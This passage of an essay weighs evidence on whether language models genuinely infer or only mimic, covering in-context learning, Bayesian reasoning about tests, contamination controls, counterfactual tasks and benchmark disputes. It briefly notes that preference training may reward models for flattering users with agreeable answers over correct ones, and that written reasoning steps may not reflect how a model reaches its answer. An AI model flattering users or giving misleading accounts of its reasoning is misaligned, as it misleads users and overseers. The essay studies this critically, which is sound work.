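Researchers who reject the parrot view point to the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a model completes with 12, although ordinary text would almost certainly have 11. The model can do this through in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a simple form of in-context learning, the model completes a repeated pattern, so if B followed A earlier in the prompt and A appears again, the model produces B. A and B can be single tokens, but A can also be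 a film review and B a label such as "positive".

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use a scale from educational research to explain why this still falls short of advanced reasoning. Its lowest levels are Remember, Understand and Apply. A student who can explain what a verb is after a lesson on verbs, or recognise a familiar one, is at the level of Understand. A linguist who works out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language is at the level of Apply, because nobody has pointed out the generalisation in advance. The researchers place language models at Understand. They argue that with "1 + 3 = 5", the person who wrote the examples did the applying by choosing ones that display the rule.

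The scale these researchers adopt lists "inferring" among the abilities that make up Understand, so they concede that a model at that level could already infer in some sense. They deny only that it has the general-purpose reasoning of human high-level thought. The linguist also extrapolates from priors, in this case knowledge of how other languages work.

Priors are also preferences among hypotheses, which, as Goodman's emeralds showed, every inductive inference needs. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues themselves cite researchers who explain in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which

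odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is under one hypothesis as under the other. Suppose a model's training makes ordinary addition 1,000 times as likely as the rule "add, then add one", and that people doing ordinary addition give an answer exactly one too high once in 1,000 sums. Each example in the prompt is then about 1,000 times as probable under the odd rule. After "1 + 3 = 5" the two rules are equally likely. After "7 + 12 = 20" the odd rule is 1,000 times as likely as ordinary addition, and 12 is the best answer.

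A statistician who did this calculation would be making an inference, and would need the prior to do it. Extrapolating from priors that the prompt selects therefore can't distinguish mimicry from inference, because the statistician does that too. Whether a network does anything equivalent is an empirical question, and Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues also cite accounts that liken in-context learning to a small amount of further training.

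### No stake in truth

Floridi and colleagues also argue that a language model has no concept of truth beyond what its training data provide. It cannot lie, because a liar must believe that the statement is false. Some philosophers therefore describe its output with Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", meaning talk produced without regard for whether it is true. Human investigators test the hypotheses they propose, which a model cannot do unless someone connects it to other tools. Floridi and colleagues add that a model tends to offer an explanation even when "I'm not sure" would be the right answer.

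Bender and colleagues also suggest asking whether a system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. If neither is, they see no communicative intent behind the text, even when someone has steered its style or topic.

Millière and Buckner describe a reply based on post-training. Training a model on people's preferences between answers favours internal states that help it produce accurate answers. On some theories of representation, this gives those states the function of tracking facts, and a state with that function can be mistaken. But Floridi and colleagues cite evidence that users often prefer a convincing answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so this kind of training may partly select for flattery. This problem is less likely when developers reward solutions that a program has checked.

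A more basic difficulty is that reasoners need not care whether their conclusions are true. As Wright observed, people also infer from propositions they think are false, and a dishonest salesman may be very good at inferring what a customer wants to hear. His indifference to truth is a good reason not to trust him, but his conclusion still depends on his evidence about the customer. The argument is stronger against the claim that models infer in the stricter sense, particularly for those who, like Boghossian, think a reasoner must be responsible for the reasoning.

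### The mimicry trap

Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London whose laboratory studies insect cognition, thinks that many who say "mimicry" are no longer responding to evidence. What he calls the mimicry trap has three elements:

- a prior commitment that some kind of entity cannot have a certain ability
- behaviour by that entity that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else
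- a way of reclassifying the behaviour, for instance as imitation or contamination, that leaves the commitment intact

Each can be reasonable on its own. The trap closes when no possible evidence could change the verdict.

Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry in her teens. In 1772 printers refused to publish it because they did not believe she could have written it, and eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her before attesting that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the error, not the wrongs. He also discusses bumblebees that learned from a demonstrator to roll a ball to a target for sugar. When alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the farther one they had seen move.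 Exact imitation would have meant rolling the farther one, but Gilestro reports that sceptics still explain such behaviour as reflex.

He offers seven warning signs. Three are serious enough that any one is sufficient: the sceptic can name no evidence that would change the verdict, says that some unobservable quality is missing, or bases the verdict on what the entity is. The other four count only as a pattern: holding the system to a stricter standard than people, raising the bar once the system has cleared it, objecting to how the system works instead of what it does, and treating its having learned as disqualifying.

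Gilestro challenges sceptics to say what would make them concede that a system was no longer mimicking. Their answer must be operational, meaning a test that someone could run, with a measurable result. It must be consistent, so that a person or animal that passed would get the same credit. Sceptics must also fix the test before the results arrive and accept the outcome.

He supports this with a Bayesian argument. Suppose sceptics say that a model lacks some essence of real intelligence, but that everything anyone could observe, inside the model or outside it, would be equally probable with or without that essence. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for any evidence, so no evidence should change either side's odds that the model has this essence.

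This reply works against "genuine understanding" when nobody says what difference it would make, but not against mimicry in general. Gilestro suggests that if no property is missing, mimicking something is doing the same thing. But a pupil who copies a neighbour's answers can match the neighbour only until the teacher separates them. A difference in how two systems reach an answer usually has consequences somewhere, although Block's lookup table shows that those consequences need not appear in conversation. An objection to how a system works is therefore not a warning sign here, because the dispute is about how the model reached its answer. Gilestro allows that such an objection can be valid in a single case.

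### Which sceptics can name a test?

Bender and colleagues do not say what result would change their minds. They cite experiments in which researchers removed misleading cues from test questions to show that models had relied on them, but they don't say that success without the cues would be enough. Their conclusion about communicative intent is based on what the training data lacked, so it does not depend on what the model goes on to do. Gilestro considers the parrot description reasonable for the models of its time but objects to people who still use it unchanged.

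Floridi and colleagues come closer to a testable claim. They expect that if a puzzle has a twist unlike any training example, people can adapt while the model may fail. Anyone can run that test on both models and people. But when a model outperforms people, they suggest that it met many similar examples in training, and they regard better explanations from newer models as more convincing imitation. They also write that if developers built an "abduction engine" into a future model, it would only reinforce their point. That is fair if the engine is a separate component, like a calculator, because the need for it shows what the model lacked. But ordinary training might produce a procedure for comparing hypotheses inside the network, and they do not say whether finding one would count against their view.

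Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues come closest to proposing a proper test. They would look for the level of Apply in tasks that models are unlikely to solve from memory and could not solve by context-directed extrapolation. They recommend altered versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9, which people can also attempt. But every prompt supplies some context and every answer draws on something learned, so a determined sceptic could attribute any success to context-directed extrapolation. To make this a proper test, they would have to list in advance some tasks that such extrapolation cannot solve.

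Someone who holds that inference requires accountability or a body cannot name a performance test for it and does not need one. Gilestro considers these views legitimate as long as nobody uses them to deny that a system has the ability in question. He also accepts sceptics' worries about contamination when they ask how much of a result comes from overlap with the training data and how to find out. He rejects these worries only when sceptics use them as an answer to every result.

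Sceptics can judge people and models by the same standard and still ask the model for a harder test, provided they would ask the same of a person with as large a memory. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues note that people have to reason through some tasks because their memory is limited, while a model with a far larger memory may not need to. The same exam score is then stronger evidence of reasoning in a person than in a model.

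### What would count against inference?

Researchers who believe that models infer can also explain away failures. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine the argument that a model lacks an ability if it fails at a task for which the ability should be enough. They reply that failure often has another cause. Models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters. People also make odd mistakes. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason.

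These are fair points, but a believer could find an excuse of this kind for any failure. Somebody who always did so would be in a similar trap, having decided in advance that the model infers and then reclassifying every failure as a lapse. Gilestro's conditions should therefore apply to believers too. An excuse is useful if it makes a prediction. If tokens are the problem with "strawberry", the model should count correctly when the user separates the letters so that each becomes its own token. If it still fails, the believer has to give up that excuse.

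Gilestro partly accepts this. He writes that researchers should now ask which failures would justify a lower opinion of the models, and that the mimicry view would have been proved right if studies of networks had found only memorised answers. But he also argues that the burden of proof has moved to those who deny that these systems are intelligent, and he defines intelligence as flexible success across many environments, particularly new ones. By that definition, a mimic that succeeded everywhere would be intelligent, so we can't use the definition to tell whether a given answer was an inference.

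Neither side should assume that its explanation of a particular answer is right. Someone who thinks a model infers facts about the towns could commit in advance to a result that would count against that view. Suppose the model were trained on two sentences that no longer shared a town. If it still output that A was north of C, and did the same with most other trios, that person would have to concede that it had not been inferring.

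## What would inference predict that mimicry would not?

Both inference and mimicry can explain why a model correctly answers that A is north of C. To choose between these explanations, researchers need cases where the two lead to different answers, such as when the training sentences no longer share a town.

Heyes (2011), in *Simple minds*, finds the same problem in an experiment in which chimpanzees chose between two kinds of token. One earned a slice of banana for the chooser alone, and the other earned a slice for a neighbour as well. The chimpanzees picked the generous token more often when a neighbour was there, which the experimenters took as evidence that they were sensitive to the needs of others. But the banana came in noisy paper. Heyes suggests that the chimpanzees had learned to like the rustling that came before the food, and the generous token produced it twice. She wants both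 explanations spelled out until they predict different things, rather than the simpler one accepted by default. For example, if the chimpanzees' preference depends on the rustling, it should disappear when the banana comes unwrapped.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Mimicry covers several explanations of the answer about A and C, which make different predictions:

- Copying. The model reproduces an answer that it has stored from a training document.
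- Recombination. It takes A from the start of "A is north of B" and C from the end of "B is north of C".
- Association without support. It has often met A's name near the word "north", perhaps because A has a North Bridge, and so it favours A.
- Evidence-sensitive inference. It combines the two sentences because both mention B.

A model may also have learned to imitate a way of reasoning. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that some reasoning consists purely of such imitation. Such a model counts as inferring here, as long as its answers follow the evidence.

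The table assumes that nothing else in the training data bears on which town is farther north.

| Change | Copying | Recombination | Association | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting sentences removed from training | Answer stays if the copied passage remains | Answer changes if a piece is lost | Answer stays | Accuracy falls to chance |
| Supporting sentences reversed | Answer stays | Answer reverses | Answer stays | Answer reverses |
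| Shared town replaced in one sentence | Answer stays | Answer stays | Answer stays | Accuracy falls to chance |
| Wording changed, structure kept | Answer often lost | Answer often lost | Answer stays if the new words have similar associations | Answer stays |
| Correct answer unlike anything in the data | Fails | Fails unless the pieces exist | Gives a familiar answer | Can succeed |
| Internal record of B's position disrupted | No effect | Little effect | No effect | Answer about A and C gets worse |
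| Arbitrary gap | Fails unless the answer leaked | Right only by luck | Right only by luck | Declines, or is right only by luck |

Researchers have altered familiar problems ("Do answers depend on having seen similar problems?"), filtered training data ("Does a model recover what was deliberately removed from its training data?") and disrupted models' internal steps ("What happens inside a network when it fills a gap?").

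Reversing the evidence does not distinguish inference from recombination. If the sentences become "C is north of B" and "B is north of A", joining the start of the first to the end of the second gives "C is north of A", which is correct. Replacing the shared town in one sentence is a better test, because recombination then keeps an answer that the data no longer support. Recombination that joins sentences only where they share a name would pass this test too, but it would fail with relations such as "is the mother of". Given that A is the mother of B and B is the mother of C, it would wrongly conclude that A is the mother of C.

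According to *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a model that relies on memory should keep its answer after a small edit that alters the meaning, and may lose it after a paraphrase. A model that reasons should change its answer when the meaning changes and keep it when only the wording does. Keeping the answer after a paraphrase is the weaker evidence of reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model can cope with new wording without reasoning, because it has learned which words tend to occur together.

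Three towns are also too few for a good test. In the two sentences, A appears only before "is north of" and C only after it, so a model could succeed by noting which names come first. Suppose instead that the training data contain four sentences, which put A north of B, B north of C, C north of D and D north of E, and the question is about B and D. Each of these comes first once and second once, so noting which names come first doesn't help. Simple recombination doesn't help either, because it produces "D is north of B" as readily as "B is north of D". In *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) tested a language model with a similar design from animal research, using a chain of seven words and avoiding the words at the ends.

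Disrupting an internal step can reveal that the same behaviour comes from different methods. Drake University's *relational learning* page describes pigeons that made choices like those about the towns. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impaired these choices only in birds that were not relying on how often each item had brought a reward. If disrupting a step in a language model has no effect, that doesn't rule out inference, because training may already have combined the two sentences and stored the conclusion. In that case, removing the sentences before training would still change the answer.

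### What one correct answer is worth

Suppose that a model gives the right date, 1900, for the station that opened ten years after the bridge. The figures that follow are illustrative, not measurements. Before the test, the odds that the model infers such dates are 1 to 4, or 20%. A model that infers gives the correct date with probability 0.6, and a mimic does so with probability 0.05. Then

likelihood ratio = 0.6 / 0.05 = 12

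odds after the answer = 1/4 × 12 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. The probability is this high largely because the question is open-ended. If the model only had to choose between two towns, a mimic would be right half the time, so the ratio could not exceed 2 and the probability could not exceed 33%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the station's date leaked into the training data, and that a mimic would then give it with probability 0.6. The chance of a correct answer from a mimic becomes

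0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16

A modest suspicion of leakage lowers the likelihood ratio to 0.6 / 0.16 = 3.75 and the probability of inference to about 48%, even though the model's answer is the same as before.

Asking for more dates may not help much. If either all the excluded documents leaked or none did, a mimic has a 20% chance of doing as well as a model that infers, however many dates the researchers ask for. The likelihood ratio therefore stays below 5, and the probability of inference stays below 56%.

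The researchers could test for a leak more effectively by asking for arbitrary details that appear only in the excluded documents, such as the name of the first ticket clerk. If a leak would let the model supply each detail with probability 0.6, the model would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time. Without a leak, it would almost always miss all five. Five failures would therefore cut the probability of a leak from 20% to about 0.3% and return the probability of inference to almost 75%. This check would miss a leak that contained only the station's date.

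The result also depends on the prior odds. At even odds, the same correct answer would give 92% without leakage and 79% with it. Some comparative psychologists would start with low odds because they follow Morgan's canon, Conwy Lloyd Morgan's rule that favours explanations by "lower" mental faculties over "higher" ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, many philosophers reject the canon, partly because it is often unclear which explanation is simpler. Language models raise the same problem, since a stored table of answers needs no reasoning but takes up more space than a list of positions to compare. *Experiment and animal minds* proposes that researchers use relevant evidence and theory, instead of a preference for simplicity, to calibrate their null hypothesis, the claim a result must overturn. It seems right to set prior odds the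 same way.

### Controls

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was reading cues in the questioner's posture. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst's test worked because it removed the cue without changing the arithmetic.

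Evidence is harder to remove cleanly from a model's training data. Retraining without the two sentences about A, B and C also changes the model in other ways, and results can vary from one training run to the next. Researchers therefore need a matched ablation, in which they instead delete an equal amount of similar text that does not bear on the answer, such as sentences about the towns' markets. If the model no longer gives the answer whichever text is deleted, the missing evidence is not a good explanation. Several training runs of each kind would show how much results vary by chance.

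Another useful comparison is a model trained on shuffled evidence. Its training data contains the same town names and the same phrase equally often, but the towns are paired at random, so the sentences no longer support the answer. Heyes describes an older version of this, the random control. In a conditioning experiment, one group of animals sees a flash of light just before each food pellet. A control group gets as many flashes and as many pellets, with no relation between them. The shuffled model's accuracy estimates how often a mimic would be right, which the example assumed to be 0.05. If the answer leaked into the rest of the corpus, that should raise the shuffled model's accuracy as well.

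Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring what Matters* that memorised partial answers and closely related information can undermine a test, even if the exact answer has not leaked. Even when researchers put all the evidence in the prompt, a model may recognise the subject and answer from memory. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which models work out features of a language from translated sentences. To hide each language's identity, the researchers first scrambled letters within its own alphabet. One model still identified between three and nine languages per run from their accented letters, so the researchers replaced those letters too.

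The number of test items matters as well. Rane and colleagues describe chimpanzees that learned to pick the picture that matched a sample, and did so correctly more than 90% of the time. Further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about what to choose when, rather than a general rule of matching. Pigeons on a similar task memorised their responses when there were 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule with larger sets of up to 768. A model that answers correctly about a few dozen towns might likewise be using stored answers, and a larger set of new towns would make that less likely.

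Researchers should also decide in advance which results would count for each explanation, as Gilestro asks of sceptics. Otherwise they can usually find an association that fits the result, a complaint the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports from animal research. The encyclopedia also describes pre-registration, in which researchers publish their methods and planned analysis before collecting data. For the towns, they could specify how much more accuracy must drop after they remove the evidence than after the matched ablation.

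These controls support what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence of what the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles presented evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared results with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. A high score on a benchmark with "reasoning" in its name may therefore be weak evidence of whether a model infers.

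### Patterns of error and the same test for people

Errors can distinguish between explanations that predict the same successes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this signature testing, as opposed to success testing. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, applied the idea to problems like the one about the towns. A reasoner could place the items on an internal scale and compare their positions. Its accuracy should then rise with the distance between items, because items far apart are easier to tell apart. A reasoner that instead works through the stated comparisons one at a time should become less accurate with distance, since each extra step is another chance to go wrong.

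Forty people learned one order of seven items. When tested on those items, they were more accurate on pairs that were far apart in the order, but they were less accurate on such pairs when they had to reason about new items from comparisons on the screen. Fifteen of 18 language models showed the same two patterns when tested on familiar facts, such as countries' populations, and on invented comparisons of people's heights. If the models only stored each answer separately, we would not expect either pattern, though distant pairs might be easier if training text compared them more often.

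Russin and colleagues also disrupted one of the models, Qwen3-32B, in two ways. Erasing its internal record of familiar rankings made it worse at questions about those rankings but did not impair its answers after step-by-step reasoning. Disabling 32 of the components that read the comparisons in the prompt had nearly the opposite effect. The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, because a single disruption might have damaged the model in general.

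Giving people the same test helps avoid holding models to a standard that people would fail. In a second experiment, people read eight statements ranking nine animals by weight and answered according to the statements. Those whose statements followed a shuffled order were less accurate than those whose statements matched reality. Language models showed a similar bias when they answered without written reasoning. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject, the models did better when the statements matched reality than when the statements reversed it. In 98 of the 110, accuracy on the reversed statements improved with more reasoning. People also sometimes fall back on what they already know, so a model that does this is not shown by that mistake alone to be only imitating.

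The test must also suit its subject. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes early experiments in which dogs seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects. The experimenters had moved the reward inside a container, and later work showed that the dogs were following the container instead. Other tests suggested that dogs can track hidden objects. If a model fails on the towns, researchers should first check that it can answer questions about each sentence separately, because a model that never learned that B is north of C couldn't have used that fact to infer anything.

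## Do answers depend on having seen similar problems?

Researchers have two main ways to find out how much a model's answers depend on similar problems in its training data. They can change a familiar problem and see whether the model still solves it, or estimate which training documents influenced an answer. Newer models have surpassed most of the models tested below, so the date of each result matters.

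### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave language models 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 62 = 100. When prompted to work step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. The procedure is the same in both, so a model that had learned addition in general should do about equally well. They call such variants counterfactual tasks and built eleven of them. In one, the knights and bishops swap starting positions in chess. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

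GPT-4 seems to have taken the new rule into account, since it got 90% of easier questions right, such as which number comes next in base 9. Ignoring the rule therefore probably doesn't explain its failures. Familiarity explains the order of its scores across bases better than difficulty does, though base 9 may also be harder because its sums tend to have more digits. Programmers use bases 8 and 16 a lot, and GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, even though base 16 is further from base 10 and needs six extra digits.

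GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples, so it was not merely reciting base-10 sums. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. However, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) found that models pick up regularities from examples in the prompt but generalise only weakly to unseen tasks.

Changing the facts of a problem instead of its rules makes it easier to keep the difficulty constant. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two small models scored 74.8% and 64.2% on ordinary problems, but 41.2% and 36.0% when the premises contradicted what the models had memorised. For *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), researchers altered the entries in a database and asked the same questions. GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy when it only had to look up an entry, but lost 10.1 and 18.9 points on two harder levels, where it had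 to join tables or reason for longer. Stronger models also lost accuracy, but less. People also tend to do worse when premises conflict with what they know.

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that six larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect on open-ended what-if questions. But these questions have no unaltered versions to compare them with, so the errors may come as much from difficulty as from unfamiliarity.

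### Likely answers and frequent facts

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 also did better with common shifts. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but decoded the same sentence from a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

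A cipher determines every letter of the answer, so a model that decoded correctly would not need to rely on which text is likely. Relying on likelihood is sensible when the evidence is unclear, as when someone reads smudged handwriting. GPT-4's errors are what one would expect if it decoded unreliably and filled in the rest with familiar phrasing.

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem in text before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 still decoded 92% of the most likely messages but only 47% of the least likely. How common a task was mattered much less than it had for earlier models. o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words, which is common, and 99.9% when using the second letters. The gap between common and rare tasks reappeared on harder versions, such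 as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

Models may struggle with rare ciphers partly because they have trouble finding the procedure. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way of generating better instructions. It helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. That test also used models from 2024 and early 2025, so none of these results shows how strong the effect is in the best current models.

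A model that relies on frequency could also confuse what is true of a thing by its nature with what is merely common. Aeroplanes have wings and aeroplanes have passengers, but only the wings are part of being an aeroplane. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) collected ratings of 208 such statements from 84 people, from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). "Because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings" averaged 2.6, while the same sentence about passengers averaged 0.6. Some psychologists argue that nobody could learn this distinction by association, because nothing in the grammar marks it.

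Hu and colleagues first tested six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, by measuring how similar their internal representations of a thing and a property were. These models hardly distinguished the two kinds of statement once the researchers controlled for how common each property was. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did the same rating task as the people. GPT-4 clearly distinguished the two kinds, while GPT-3.5 barely did, and GPT-4's ratings followed people's more closely (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.49 for GPT-3.5). Only these two models can be compared fairly, because the older ones took a different test. GPT-4's success suggests that a model can learn more than frequency from text, although training on people's preferences may also have helped.

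### New numbers and irrelevant details

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school-level word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times. Models' scores varied between versions and usually fell when the numbers changed.

Small changes of this kind are weak evidence. If a model has a 0.9 probability of solving each problem, independently of the others, its score on sets of 100 will usually range from about 84 to 96 by chance. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

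GSM-Symbolic reports a larger effect from adding an irrelevant detail. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, depending on the model. School word problems seldom include a number that the solution doesn't need, so subtracting the five looks like imitation of the usual pattern, though a hurried pupil might make the same mistake.

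These models date from 2024. AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved open problems, so school arithmetic is no longer a challenge. But those successes don't directly measure how easily an irrelevant detail misleads a model.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared models that reason in text with ordinary models on four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each size. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size the accuracy of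 both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to produce less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm did not help.

Critics of language models welcomed the paper. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented it as further evidence that models cannot reason reliably beyond the distribution of their training data.

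In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. In another of the puzzles, pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three. This is impossible with six or more pairs, but the models still got zero for not solving it. In the Tower of Hanoi tests, listing the moves for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens at about 10 per move, more than the 64,000 that the models could produce. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that solves 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one.

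The objection about the river is decisive for those cases. The objection about length is weaker, because Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. The program is also poor evidence of reasoning, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models could have memorised the solution. Lawsen also says he ran too few trials for a firm statistical result.

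*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when it solved the puzzle in stages so that it never had to write a long answer at once. However, it succeeded on solvable river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly even if it has learned the procedure. If it gets one move in 1,000 wrong, and a single wrong move makes the answer wrong, it will fail most problems that take thousands of moves.

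| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Because each added disk doubles the number of moves, a constant rate of slips therefore looks like a collapse when results are plotted against the number of disks. *BeyondBench* (2025) similarly reports that, with seven disks, reasoning models set up the problem correctly and made many valid moves before losing track of the disks. But slips do not explain why models wrote less reasoning on the larger puzzles.

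*Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad et al., 2025) proposes defining reasoning by this kind of test. A model reasons if it stays accurate on problems whose shortest solutions are more complex than any in its training data. By this standard, someone who can read the Roman numerals IV and XX should be able to work out LXXXIX. The definition makes the question testable, but only when researchers know what was in the training data. It also confuses having a procedure with carrying it out flawlessly, since people who can add still often make mistakes in long calculations.

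In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage? A Data Distribution Lens* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University controlled the training data completely by training small networks from scratch. The networks learned to transform strings of letters, for instance by shifting each letter along the alphabet or rotating the letters' positions, and to write out the steps. They were almost perfect on combinations of operations they had practised but almost always failed on new ones, even when the written steps looked sensible. A little extra training on the new combinations restored their accuracy. This is clear evidence that a network can imitate the form of reasoning without having a general procedure. But these networks were tiny and had seen only a few operations, so the result does not transfer directly to models trained on trillions of varied tokens.

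In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck attributes Apple's results to a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete, and says models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks newer models have mostly absorbed longer examples, not learned the algorithms. He calls what they do "approximate retrieval", somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning. His laboratory found that replacing correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not make a model worse at a formal task. This is good evidence that the written steps need not describe how a model reaches its answer, but the model may still infer in some way the text does not show.

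### New environments in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the best models scored under 1%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models failed. In a game about mirror reflection, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but did not commit to it, and kept returning to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely to settle on a false rule and act on it. In one game it mistook something for a progress timer and spent its opening moves clicking around because of that. The problem was that the models did not use the results of their moves to choose between their hypotheses. Starting from familiar games is not a fault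 in itself, since people do it too.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Both scores show that language models can cope with games of this kind, although the results from March had seemed to show that they could not. If the scored games stayed out of the training data, copying cannot explain these scores.

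The scores are not enough to determine how Astra solved the games. Developers had eight months to train models on similar games, and a model that has practised on many games may only need to recombine a few familiar rules. The result also depends partly on the software around the model, since the scores differed by almost 30 points between setups. A stronger test of inference would change one rule in a game Astra had already solved and measure how quickly Astra stopped using the old rule.

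### Test questions in the training data

All of these tests are easier to pass if the questions, or close relatives of them, are in the training data. Researchers call this overlap contamination, a form of leakage. Shojaee and colleagues noticed a possible sign of it in results from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, but models scored lower, possibly because the newer questions had had less time to spread online.

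Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the search returned both much of the wording and the correct answer. The researchers then had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions to describe their subjects indirectly. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell by 14.6 points, while GPT-4o's did not fall.

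This fits the idea that some models recognise familiar wording, but the rewording may also have made the questions harder. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored 29.2% on the original questions, where guessing among four options would earn 25%, which looks like a fault in the test. Reddy and Karmakar estimated that contamination raises overall scores by 4 points, but they calculated this figure by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4 rather than measuring it.

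A third experiment tested whether the models could restore a hidden word in a question or a hidden wrong answer option. It treated success as a sign of memorisation and flagged 72.5% of questions on average. But a good reader can often infer a missing word from its context, so this figure is weak evidence of how many questions the models had memorised.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

The most direct test of whether an answer depends on a document, deleting it and training the model again, is impossible to run for every document in a large model's training data. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), estimate the effect without retraining. They approximate how much the log probability of an answer a would change if training gave a document d slightly more weight:

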